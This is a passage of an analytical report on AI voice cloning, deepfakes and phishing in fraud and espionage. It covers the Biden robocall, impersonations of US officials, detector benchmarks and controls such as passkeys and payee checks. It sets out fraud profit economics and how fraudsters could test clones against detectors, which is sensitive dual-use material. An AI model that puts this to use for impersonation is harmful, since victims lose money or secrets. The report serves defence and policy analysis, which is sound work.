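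| Change from the starting point | Profit per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|
| No change | $175 |
| Tailoring becomes free | $205 |
| Software follows up each click for 2 cents | $290 |
| Emails get as many clicks as hand-written ones | $461 |
| Conversion rate doubles | $507 |
| Banks stop half the payments | $9 |
| Banks stop half the payments, but software follows up | $124 |

Lower prices help fraudsters least. At three cents an email, tailoring is already a small part of the cost, and making it free adds $30 to their profit. In Squire's experiment, the most expensive model cost more than 25 times as much per payment as the cheapest ones, but its cost of 13 cents is still trivial compared with $35.

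Better models help more, because they can raise the share of people who respond and the share of responders who pay. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated fraud on a social platform with 16 language models and found that the more capable models were generally better at it. The strongest, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had success rates of 60–64% in conversations. But the targets were simulated too, and large-scale fraud also required the models to attract targets in public and get the money transferred.

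The later stages of a scam have more room for improvement than the first message. The hand-written emails already got clicks from 24% of recipients, so the click rate could at most roughly quadruple, whereas a conversion rate of 2.35% could in principle rise about fortyfold. A model that is better at getting people to pay could therefore be worth much more to a fraudster than one that writes better emails. But syndicates still reserve that stage for senior staff.

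Greater autonomy is worth more where wages are higher. When workers earn $2.25 an hour, letting software follow up the clicks adds $115 to the campaign's profit. At the average US wage of $34.55, the same work would cost about $1,800, and the campaign would lose $1,500 if people did it. Autonomous software may therefore matter most to fraudsters without cheap or forced labour, such as someone working alone in a rich country. It would also let that person send 100,000 emails instead of 1,000, although response rates would probably fall as people received more of them.

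Automation also makes blocking payments a weaker deterrent to fraud. This campaign becomes unprofitable once banks stop 53% of the payments if human workers follow up on the clicks, but banks would have to stop 87% if software does it. Below that level, each blocked payment still saves a victim's money, but the fraudster has no financial reason to quit.

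## Impersonation used to influence or spy

By blocking a payment, a bank can protect a victim who has already believed an impersonator. That safeguard doesn't exist when the impersonator wants to influence a vote or obtain a secret, because there is no payment to block. Such an impersonator can send one fake to many people or approach each target separately. Sending the same recording to thousands of phones was already cheap, so AI helps with mass messages mainly by making the fake more convincing. When the impersonator approaches targets separately, AI can also save labour.

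### The cloned Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can vote again in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script for the fake Biden calls, which included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a ruling by the US telecommunications regulator, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on the morning before the calls. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions made with ElevenLabs software. The magician received $150 for the work, about 1.6 cents for each of the 9,581 calls that a broadcasting company then placed.

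Kramer also forged the caller ID to show the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. This made the message more believable, but it also gave suspicious recipients a real person to ring. The former chair had heard from 11 strangers by about 8 p.m. and alerted the state attorney general's office the next morning, a day before the vote. Impersonations broadcast to many people are easy to expose because some recipients will recognise the fake and complain.

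The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the offence was so serious. The offence was falsifying the caller ID, so the FCC could have fined him even if a human impersonator had voiced the message. The FCC had to prove that he meant to deceive voters, but it didn't have to prove that anyone believed him. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the campaign, agreed to pay $1 million.

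In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), he told jurors he made the calls as a warning about AI. His behaviour at the time doesn't fit that explanation very well. He texted the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and took responsibility only after the magician went public.

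Kramer lost a civil case brought by three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. He never appeared in court, so the judge accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations without a trial. Civil claims also require less proof than criminal charges. A magistrate judge calculated damages of $2,500 per voter and tripled them to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). According to the League, the final judgment in November 2025 also permanently barred him from running similar robocalls in any US election. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the next month that he had refused to pay the FCC's fine, and a lawyer on the plaintiffs' side said Kramer planned to defy the court as well.

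None of these proceedings established whether the calls kept anyone from voting. The three voters who sued had all realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and they all voted. But anyone who sues over a fake must have recognised it, so their experience is weak evidence about the other recipients.

If one recipient in 100 had stayed at home because of the calls, turnout would have fallen by about 96 votes, too few to notice in the statewide total. Voter records show who voted, so researchers could compare the 9,581 people called with an equal number of similar people who weren't. At a turnout of around 50%, they could reliably detect a drop of about two percentage points, or 190 votes, but could easily miss anything smaller.

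### Approaching officials one at a time

In spring 2025, senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Donald Trump's chief of staff. The impersonator seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been cloned. Some at first took the texts for official White House requests, while others thought the texts didn't sound like her.

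That May, the FBI warned that impersonators had been using texts and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials since April. They tried to get into personal accounts, partly by sending links that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging platform. An impersonator who gets into an account can then approach the owner's contacts.

In the best-known case, someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in mid-June 2025, using an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name that looked like his government email address. The impersonator contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two of them received voicemails, which suit a cloned voice because the target can't ask questions. It was also plausible that Rubio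 would use Signal, since a Signal group chat about military strikes that included him had become public in March.

In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025), an unnamed official calls the impersonation attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". But the department was still investigating, and officials have reason to play down a security failure.

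By December 2025 the FBI had traced such impersonation back to 2023. The FBI's warning, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), describes a typical approach. The impersonator sends a text, briefly discusses a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. There, the impersonator may ask about trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a possible seat on a company's board. Impersonators asked some targets for a passport copy or a code that would let the impersonator copy the target's contacts. They asked others to wire money abroad, so the same methods serve both spying and fraud. The FBI didn't disclose how many people complied or what they gave away.

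The ability to tailor messages quickly probably matters less for the most valuable targets. Access to a foreign minister's messages could justify weeks of a spy's time, so saving half an hour of research makes little difference, though a good voice clone might make more. The time saved matters more for lesser targets, such as the relatives and acquaintances of officials, whom the FBI also lists.

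CBS News also describes a separate campaign, which industry investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers invented a State Department official instead of imitating a real one, so there was no familiar voice to clone. They invited scholars, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting, and tried to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts. Anyone who did would almost certainly have given the attackers lasting access to their email.

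### Breaking into accounts without a cloned voice

The most successful of these spying campaigns may not have needed AI. In March 2026, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* that Russian intelligence services had broken into thousands of messaging accounts. The targets included officials, military personnel and journalists. The attackers often posed as Signal's support service, warned of suspicious activity, and asked for a verification code or PIN. Sometimes they posed as someone the target knew and sent a link or QR code that connected the attackers' device to the account.

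The campaign was still running in June, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). By then, the attackers were also asking users for the key to their message backups, which would let the attackers read old conversations. A stolen key would keep working until the victim generated a new one, even if the victim opened a new account with the same phone number.

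The two agencies don't say whether the attackers used AI. The attackers could have used it to write or translate their messages, but one sample refers to "suspicious activity on your device, which have led to data leak", an error a good language model would be unlikely to make. The campaign supports the institutional view that what a person must provide to gain access matters most, because once a target had handed over the right code, the attackers didn't need to sound like anyone. But the agencies don't report how many people the attackers contacted, so the thousands of compromised accounts don't show that this method worked more often than voice clones.

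The suspected Russian group that Anthropic described used AI in this kind of spying, but for automation rather than for imitating a particular official.

### The US elections of 2026

Before the November midterms, the FBI warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices to steal money and voter data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The scammers also set up fake voter-registration pages and political action committees, which supposedly raise money for campaigns. These scams used the election as a pretext, so they are evidence of fraud rather than of attempts to change the result.

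Political campaigns themselves spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This implies that they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024, so the increase is large mostly because they spent so little before. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) counted more than 200 such ads by late October.

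Some of these ads were not impersonation. An obvious caricature of an opponent works like a cartoon, but an ad that viewers mistake for real footage leads them to believe the opponent said something they never said. The spending total includes both kinds.

After the election, Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won the Senate race in Texas. The deepfakes didn't defeat him, but he might have won by more without them. Campaigns may also make more deepfakes of strong opponents, in which case heavily deepfaked candidates would often win even if the ads did some damage.

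*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes campaigns using AI bots that imitate a candidate's style to exchange personalised texts with individual voters. The candidate has approved these bots, so this isn't impersonation in the sense used for fraud, even if some voters think they are texting the candidate. But someone could build a similar bot without permission and use it to give voters false information.

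Iranian operatives combined the two approaches by inventing seven reporters and trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, as OpenAI reported in October. They used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write the stories, and some legitimate outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The operatives had to fool only a few editors to reach the outlets' readers. Publication shows that they fooled those editors, but not that the stories changed any reader's mind.

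The known political cases are therefore mostly broadcasts, while people impersonating officials have approached selected targets individually. None of these cases clearly involves an impostor holding a different conversation with each of thousands of voters, although AI has made that much cheaper.

### Why the harm is hard to measure

Victims of fraud usually discover that their money is gone and know how much they lost. A voter who stayed home because of a fake call may never learn that it was fake. Even if she does, she may not know whether she would have voted without the call. Researchers can check whether someone voted, but because ballots are secret, they can't check whether a deepfake changed that person's choice.

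Stolen secrets are also hard to count because a spy who copies a diplomat's messages leaves the originals in place, so the diplomat may notice nothing. If the government does notice, it may keep quiet to avoid revealing what it knows. The damage depends on what the messages contained and how the spy uses them, so one compromised account could matter more than a thousand others.

Experiments can measure beliefs more directly. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented fabricated political scandals to Americans in different formats. Many people believed the deepfake videos, but no more than they believed the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. This is evidence against the idea that fake video is especially deceptive. The experiments used older deepfakes, though, and believing a story about a politician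 does not necessarily change how someone votes.

### Whether fakes help people dismiss genuine recordings

Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine evidence. A politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is a deepfake, and this may sound more plausible as more people learn about deepfakes. Researchers call this benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend".

In the listening tests by Müller and Choong and by Barrington and colleagues, people judged roughly a third of genuine recordings to be fake, but the researchers had asked them to look for fakes. People watching the news might be much less suspicious, and the speakers in those tests weren't politicians trying to escape a scandal.

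*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults were shown real political scandals with varying responses from the politician. This claim won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent when people had only read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen a video of it.

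The dividend is real, but in these experiments it came mostly from denying written reports, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed. Denying video worked much less well. It may work better now that convincing fakes are common, since the experiments predate today's video generators. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of known fakes. Researchers could do that by showing a random half of participants a famous deepfake, then showing everyone a genuine recording and the politician's denial.

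Partisanship may matter as much as technology in whether people believe a political video. When Barari and colleagues asked people to tell real political videos from deepfakes, party loyalty made a large difference to how well they recognised the real videos, but not the deepfakes. This would make sense if people are quick to doubt footage that embarrasses their own side. The existence of deepfakes may give them an excuse to dismiss videos they already wanted to disbelieve.

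## Whether software can detect the fake

Listeners asked to spot fakes mistake about a third of genuine voices for synthetic ones. Software can examine details that people can't hear, and a bank could run it on every call.

### What a detector learns

An audio detector is usually a neural network trained on many thousands of recordings labelled genuine or fake. Training adjusts the network until it mostly gives fakes higher scores than genuine recordings. Developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags any recording that scores above it.

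The network learns to use any difference that separates the real recordings from the fake ones in its training set. These differences may include faint traces left by the vocoder, but if the fakes happen to start with shorter silences, the network will also use the length of the silence. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, a 2026 paper on audio detection, suggests that some detectors rely on high-frequency traces that background noise or compression can wipe out.

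These clues may be missing from fakes made with a different generator, or may mean something else in a different language. *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) found severe biases in otherwise strong detectors, depending on audio quality, language and the speaker's gender. A detector with a low average error rate can therefore have a much higher one for some of a bank's customers.

Processing can also make genuine speech resemble fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) points out that some compression software now uses neural networks, which can leave traces like those of a speech generator. Software that removes background noise may do the same. A detector could then pick up these traces in a genuine caller's voice and wrongly flag the caller as an impostor.

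Video detectors work in a similar way but usually examine a sample of frames. Most are designed for videos in which the fake part is a face and stays fake throughout, so they do worse when only some of the people on screen are fake.

### From the benchmark to other recordings

ASVspoof is a long-running competition in detecting synthetic speech. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Wang and colleagues invited the makers of the five best systems in one part of the latest competition to test them on other collections of recordings, and four accepted.

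| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The systems did worse on fakes made with older technology than on newer ones. This suggests that unfamiliar recordings are harder for them to judge than realistic ones, though the genuine speech in the older collections was also unfamiliar.

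Even these error rates are lower than a bank would see in practice, because researchers calculate them by choosing the best threshold after seeing the answers, while a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. The top-ranked system in that part of the competition separated fake from genuine speech very well, but at the threshold the organisers had set beforehand, it did no better than accepting or rejecting every recording. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the system's scores, so the problem was in how the detector was set up rather than in what it had learned.

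*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media in 52 languages that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Three open-source audio detectors fell from 0.99 or more on older test data to 0.43–0.58 on this media. Video detectors fell from 0.87–0.96 to 0.50–0.63.

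Commercial products did better. The best audio detector was right 89% of the time and the best video detector 78%. These products wrongly flagged about 7% of the genuine audio and a fifth of the genuine video, as calculated from other figures that Chandra and colleagues report.

People had often submitted these items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so everyday recordings may be easier to classify. But the audio result may be too favourable to commercial detectors. When the researchers couldn't trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two such detectors classified it as fake.

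Detectors improve a lot when trained on recent fakes. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of their collection, the best audio detector reached 86% accuracy, close to the commercial one. Background music still lowered accuracy by about 18%, and a fraudster can easily add music.

Newer competitions show that detectors have improved but still make mistakes. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 recordings in four languages, with added noise, echoes and compression. The fakes came from ten generators, including recent ones. The winner had an equal error rate of 5.1%, while an open-source detector trained on data from 2019 had one of 42.6%, not much better than guessing. The second-placed team's rate rose from 1.3% in an English practice round to 5.7% in the final.

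In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let teams train detectors on fake speech from 20 generators, then tested the detectors on fakes from other generators. The winner scored 90.7% on a measure that weights genuine and fake speech equally. The leading systems' mistakes were concentrated in fakes from certain generators and in speech replayed through a loudspeaker.

Averages like these understate the danger from a fraudster who can test his clones against a detector and use whichever generator it handles worst. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but the rate was 0.5% for the easiest kind of fake and 7.7% for the hardest.

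Fake video remains harder to detect. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on the videos that Chandra and colleagues had collected. It scored 0.82, slightly above the best commercial score of 2024. But when they set it to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. BitMind keeps retraining its detectors on new fakes. Across successive versions, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.94 on videos from generators that the older version had never seen.

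### Over a telephone line

Phone lines cut off most sound above about 3,400 hertz, which removes clues for both software and listeners. A detector described in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an error rate of 1.2% on clean recordings but did much worse on speech compressed for a narrow phone channel. Developers have since reduced this weakness. The 2026 detector that averaged 3.6% had error rates between 2.9% and 4.5% across the kinds of compression tested.

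The most realistic test of phone calls comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), which had 80 people around the world play customers and fraudsters in calls to a bank. Those playing fraudsters used ten speech generators and fed the fake voice directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. The researchers' preferred detector caught 88% of the directly fed fakes and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine clips.

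Better training data mattered more than a bigger model. The researchers sent some of their training recordings through real phone calls. A small detector trained on these and other processed recordings caught 89% of the fakes fed to it directly, although it was about one-ninetieth the size of the preferred detector.

A live call also gives the detector little time. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), most detectors are designed to analyze a whole recording. Delgado and colleagues averaged their results over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. If the sobbing in the Martinez call was cloned, a detector would have had only those few sentences in which to catch it, because the man who spoke next used his own voice.

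### One fake call in 10,000

Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 fakes. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls, or about 105 false alarms for each fake it catches.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million calls | False alarms per fake caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
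|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

Catching every fake would hardly change these ratios, because genuine calls are so numerous that the false positive rate matters far more. The 5.1% error rate of the winner in Luong and colleagues' competition would produce about 540 false alarms per fake caught. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 detectors "clear 95%". If such a detector wrongly flagged even a few per cent of genuine calls, false alarms would still far outnumber the fakes it caught.

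The false positive rate a bank can accept depends on what it does with an alarm. Suppose it takes 50,000 calls a day, five of them fake. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 500 customers a day. That might be acceptable if each only had to answer an extra security question, but not if the bank froze their accounts. If the bank sent flagged callers to a fraud specialist and wanted about half the alarms to be correct, it would need a rate of around 0.01%.

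The bank could also make the detector useful without improving its accuracy by running it only on risky calls, such as requests to reset a password or pay a large sum to a new account. If one in 200 of those calls is fake, a false positive rate of 1% produces only about two false alarms per fake caught.

A phone maker has a harder problem, because its customers mostly receive ordinary calls from people they know. At a false-warning rate of 1%, someone who gets five calls a day would see about 18 false warnings a year, but she would receive a cloned call only once every five or six years. By then she would probably have stopped paying attention to the warnings. Limiting false warnings to one per decade would require a rate of about 0.005%.

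Existing tests are too small to show whether a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.01%. Delgado and colleagues had 1,143 genuine clips, so their 1% false alarm rate corresponds to about 11 clips. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 genuine calls without a false alarm.

### Phishing emails

Text gives a detector less evidence than sound does, because a well-written email from a language model may contain nothing that a person wouldn't write. That helps explain why the university's spam filter missed all but one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. A fake conference invitation can be worded just like a real one, so the filter would have had to check whether the conference existed.

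Language models can also act as detectors. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, missing ten, and raised no false alarms. But with so few genuine emails, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%, since a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

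An employee who receives 50 genuine emails a day would get seven or eight false alarms daily at a rate of 15%, but only about one a month at 0.1%. Showing that a detector stays below 0.1% would require testing it on about 3,000 genuine emails without a mistake. Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may well stay below that rate, but the 2024 test can't establish this.

The models caught more phishing when Heiding and colleagues asked them whether an email was suspicious instead of what its purpose was. The researchers report no increase in false alarms. But asking about suspicion would be expected to cause more of them, and 18 emails are too few to rule out an increase.

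### Looking at behaviour instead

A detector can examine what the sender does instead of how the message was made. An email system can check whether a supplier has written from this address before. A phone company can notice a number that makes thousands of short calls to strangers. Software that follows a conversation can look for a familiar script, such as one in which a caller claims to be from the bank, demands secrecy and asks the customer to move money to a "safe account".

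Such clues may outlast flaws in the sound. A fraudster can switch to a better voice generator in minutes, but he will find it much harder to avoid contacting strangers or asking for money, data or access. The repeated sender names in Czybik and colleagues' emails are one such clue. If the emails in the filter test were spread over all 12 invented senders, each name appeared about 330 times on average.

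Behavioural detection also works when the voice is real. Software that followed the conversation might have recognised the ransom demand in the Martinez call. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that detecting synthetic media and preventing deception are different goals. It describes a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew when the employer required in-person attendance, so the employer didn't need to prove that the video was fake.

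Fraudsters can adapt here too, by using more sender names, calling from hijacked accounts, or having a language model reword the script for every victim. Honest people also sometimes behave like fraudsters. A bank's real fraud department makes urgent calls about suspicious payments, and a son who really has crashed his car may call from a stranger's phone and ask for money.

*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) tests detectors by pairing constructed scam calls with lawful calls on similar subjects. It adds new scam patterns in monthly editions and keeps the old ones unchanged, so researchers can see whether a detector handles new scams. Some detectors tended to give nearly every call the same answer. A detector that calls everything fraud would catch every scam, so judging a detector requires knowing both the share of scams it catches and the share of lawful calls it flags.

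Some phones apply the same idea during a call, using software that analyses what the caller says and warns the user if it resembles a scam. The software runs on the phone, so the conversation doesn't have to go to a company's servers. The warnings cover all scam calls, not just those with cloned voices, so there is more fraud to detect. If one call in 500 were a scam, and the software caught 80% of scams and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other calls, about 62% of its warnings would be correct.

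The warning must also come before the user pays, and they must believe it. A fraudster posing as the bank could tell the user in advance to ignore any alert. The useful measures are therefore the share of real scam calls flagged in time, the number of false warnings per thousand ordinary calls, and the share of warned users who stop. A phone maker's total number of warnings doesn't measure any of these.

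### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A speech generator can add a watermark, a faint pattern that listeners can't hear but software can find. The software can then check for a known pattern instead of relying on flaws in the sound. If the pattern encodes 32 yes-or-no values, and ordinary speech matches each of them by chance half the time, all 32 would match by accident in about one in four billion recordings. In practice, a detector has to tolerate some damage to the pattern, which makes accidental matches more likely, but its false positive rate can still be far lower than that of a detector that looks for flaws.

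The pattern also has to survive transmission to the listener. Phone compression discards sounds that people barely notice, and an inaudible watermark is easiest to hide in those same sounds. A stronger pattern survives better but is more likely to be audible. Playing the clone through a loudspeaker, adding noise or changing its speed may damage the pattern further.

A watermark can identify only speech from generators that add one. If 60% of cloned calls came from such generators and the watermark survived in 80% of those calls, a perfect watermark detector would catch 48% of the clones. That share would probably fall as fraudsters switched to generators that don't add watermarks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may be able to remove the step that adds the watermark, or choose a model that never had one.

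A father who gets a call in his son's voice learns very little if his phone finds no watermark, because the caller could be his son or a fraudster using a generator that doesn't add one. Finding a watermark doesn't prove fraud either, since someone who has lost their voice through illness may use a synthetic copy of it to ring their bank. Watermarks are more useful for tracing a recording afterwards, for example to find out which company's software produced a fake political robocall.

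## Whether authentication and payment controls stop impersonators

An identity check can stop even a perfect fake if it verifies something the impersonator can't copy, over a channel the impersonator didn't choose. For example, a parent who gets a call from someone who sounds like their son can ring the son's usual number.

Many common checks meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

| Check | Can an impersonator copy or obtain what it verifies? | Who chooses the channel? |
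|---|---|---|
| Recognising a voice or face | Yes, with a clone or deepfake | The impersonator |
| Voice-recognition software at a bank | Often | The impersonator, who rings the bank |
| One-time code sent to a customer's phone | Yes, by persuading the customer to reveal it | The impersonator |
| Family code word | Only if someone reveals it | The impersonator |
| Ringing a stored number | Only by taking over the phone or the number | The person checking |
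| Passkey | Only by taking over the device or account that holds it | The browser, which checks the website's address |

### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice, using software that compares the caller's voice with a recording made when the customer enrolled. The comparison relies on the same kinds of features that cloning software reproduces, so a good clone should score well.

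In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, used a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs to pass the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank. His first attempts failed, and he also had to give his date of birth, which a fraudster could often find out. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, altered cloned speech to remove the flaws that anti-spoofing software looks for, and fooled some systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, one four-second attack worked about 10% of the time.

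Speech generators and bank software have changed since both tests, so neither gives a current success rate. A bank can also lock the account after one failed attempt or run a deepfake detector alongside the voice check, though it then has to handle the detector's false alarms. A bank shouldn't release money on a voice match alone, though a mismatch is a good reason to ask more questions.

### Call-backs, code words and second approvers

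*Truffa fondi da salvare*, a customer warning from Fideuram's owner, Intesa Sanpaolo, advises anyone who gets an alarming call about their account to hang up and contact the bank directly.

Call-backs can fail if the stored number reaches an impostor. A fraudster posing as a supplier might send a firm "new contact details" months before asking for money, or persuade a phone company to move someone's number to his own SIM card. More basically, the target may never make the call. In the Martinez case, the mother rang her daughter only after wiring $5,400, according to Arshad, and that call ended the deception.

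Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommends that families agree on a code word. A code word can help when a call-back can't, for example if a son really has lost his phone. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for it, say it first, or excuse a sobbing child who doesn't answer. So the family needs to agree in advance that nobody sends money without hearing the word, and to replace the word once anyone has said it to a stranger.

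Firms can require a second person to approve large payments. Suppose two employees would each spot half of all fraudulent requests. If they check independently, a quarter of those requests get past both, but if the second employee trusts the first instead of checking, half get through, the same as with one approver.

BusinessOnline's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a manager at an unnamed Italian bank approved more than €23.8 million in payments after receiving emails from a mailbox that seemed to belong to a colleague. Asking the colleague in person or calling a number already on file would probably have exposed the fraud, whether or not AI wrote the emails.

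Security advisers recommend code words for families, and call-backs and second approvers for firms, but mostly on the basis of logic and individual cases. No well-known trial has randomly assigned families or firms to use these measures and compared their losses. The closest evidence is from the ViKing role-play, in which the software ended its attempt when participants offered to transfer the call or asked for an email, though a human fraudster might have kept trying.

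### Caller ID, passkeys and signed media

In the United States, phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller ID. The company that originates a call digitally signs it and states how confident it is that the caller is allowed to use the number shown. The receiving company checks the signature and can block or label suspicious calls. This makes it harder for a fraudster to display a bank's real number.

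Older telephone equipment can drop the signature, and calls from abroad may arrive without one. The system also relies on the signing company to rate calls correctly. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating, although the number shown belonged to a former party chair. Even a correct signature verifies only the number, and a fraudster can cheaply rent a genuine American one. Caller-ID authentication wouldn't have helped the mother in Martinez, because the call came from a number she didn't know. The share of calls that carry signatures doesn't measure how much fraud the system prevents, only how widely companies use it.

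Passkeys protect logins much better. The customer's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a random challenge from the website. The browser allows this only at the web address the customer created the passkey for, so a fake bank site can't get a signature that works on the real one. The customer also has no code to read out to a caller.

Physical security keys work on the same principle. Google began requiring them in early 2017, and reported in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. In research Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while no user who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. People who choose security keys may be more careful than others, but the way the keys work gives good reason to think that they account for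 most of the difference.

A passkey helps less if the website still accepts a password, or if the help desk will reset the account for a convincing caller. A passkey also can't stop a user from approving an attacker's device. In the Russian campaign against messaging accounts, some victims gave the attackers access by following a link or scanning a QR code.

Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a photo, video or audio file, describing how the file was made and changed. Anyone with suitable software can check whether the file still matches the record. This could help a newspaper verify a photograph, but an ordinary phone call carries no such record.

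Most genuine files don't have a signed record, and many websites remove it when users upload a picture, so a missing record is hardly evidence of a fake. A valid record can also mislead. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it hadn't captured. Advocates recommend signed records mainly because of how the records work, not because trials have shown that they reduce impersonation fraud.

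### When the real customer makes the payment

These login checks don't stop an impersonator who persuades the real customer to pay. ABF (2025), a decision by Italy's banking arbitrator, records one man's account of such a fraud. Someone posing as the Carabinieri, a national police force, kept him on the phone for just over three hours, with only short breaks. The man took time off work to follow the instructions. He became suspicious and asked to see the caller, who avoided the request. He then handed a transfer form to a bank clerk, who sent the money immediately.

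In another decision, ABF (2025) records a complaint from a customer who believed that a caller was from his bank and was helping him protect €30,000 in savings. He made three transfers at the counter and one top-up, €36,946 in all. A real bank employee then contacted him about the payments and told him he might have been deceived.

To protect such customers, a bank has to check who will receive the payment and whether the customer's reason for paying is true.

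### Payee checks and delays

A payee check compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banks introduced one in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer one since 9 October 2025. The check can reveal that a "safe account" supposedly belonging to the customer or the bank is in a money mule's name.

A fraudster can avoid a mismatch in a payee check by giving the mule's real name and explaining why the payment must go to that person, or by opening an account for a company with a plausible name. The check therefore works best when the pretext requires a particular person or institution to receive the money. Its effect on losses is hard to isolate. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, mentions payee checks as another possible reason for falling losses but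 doesn't estimate their effect.

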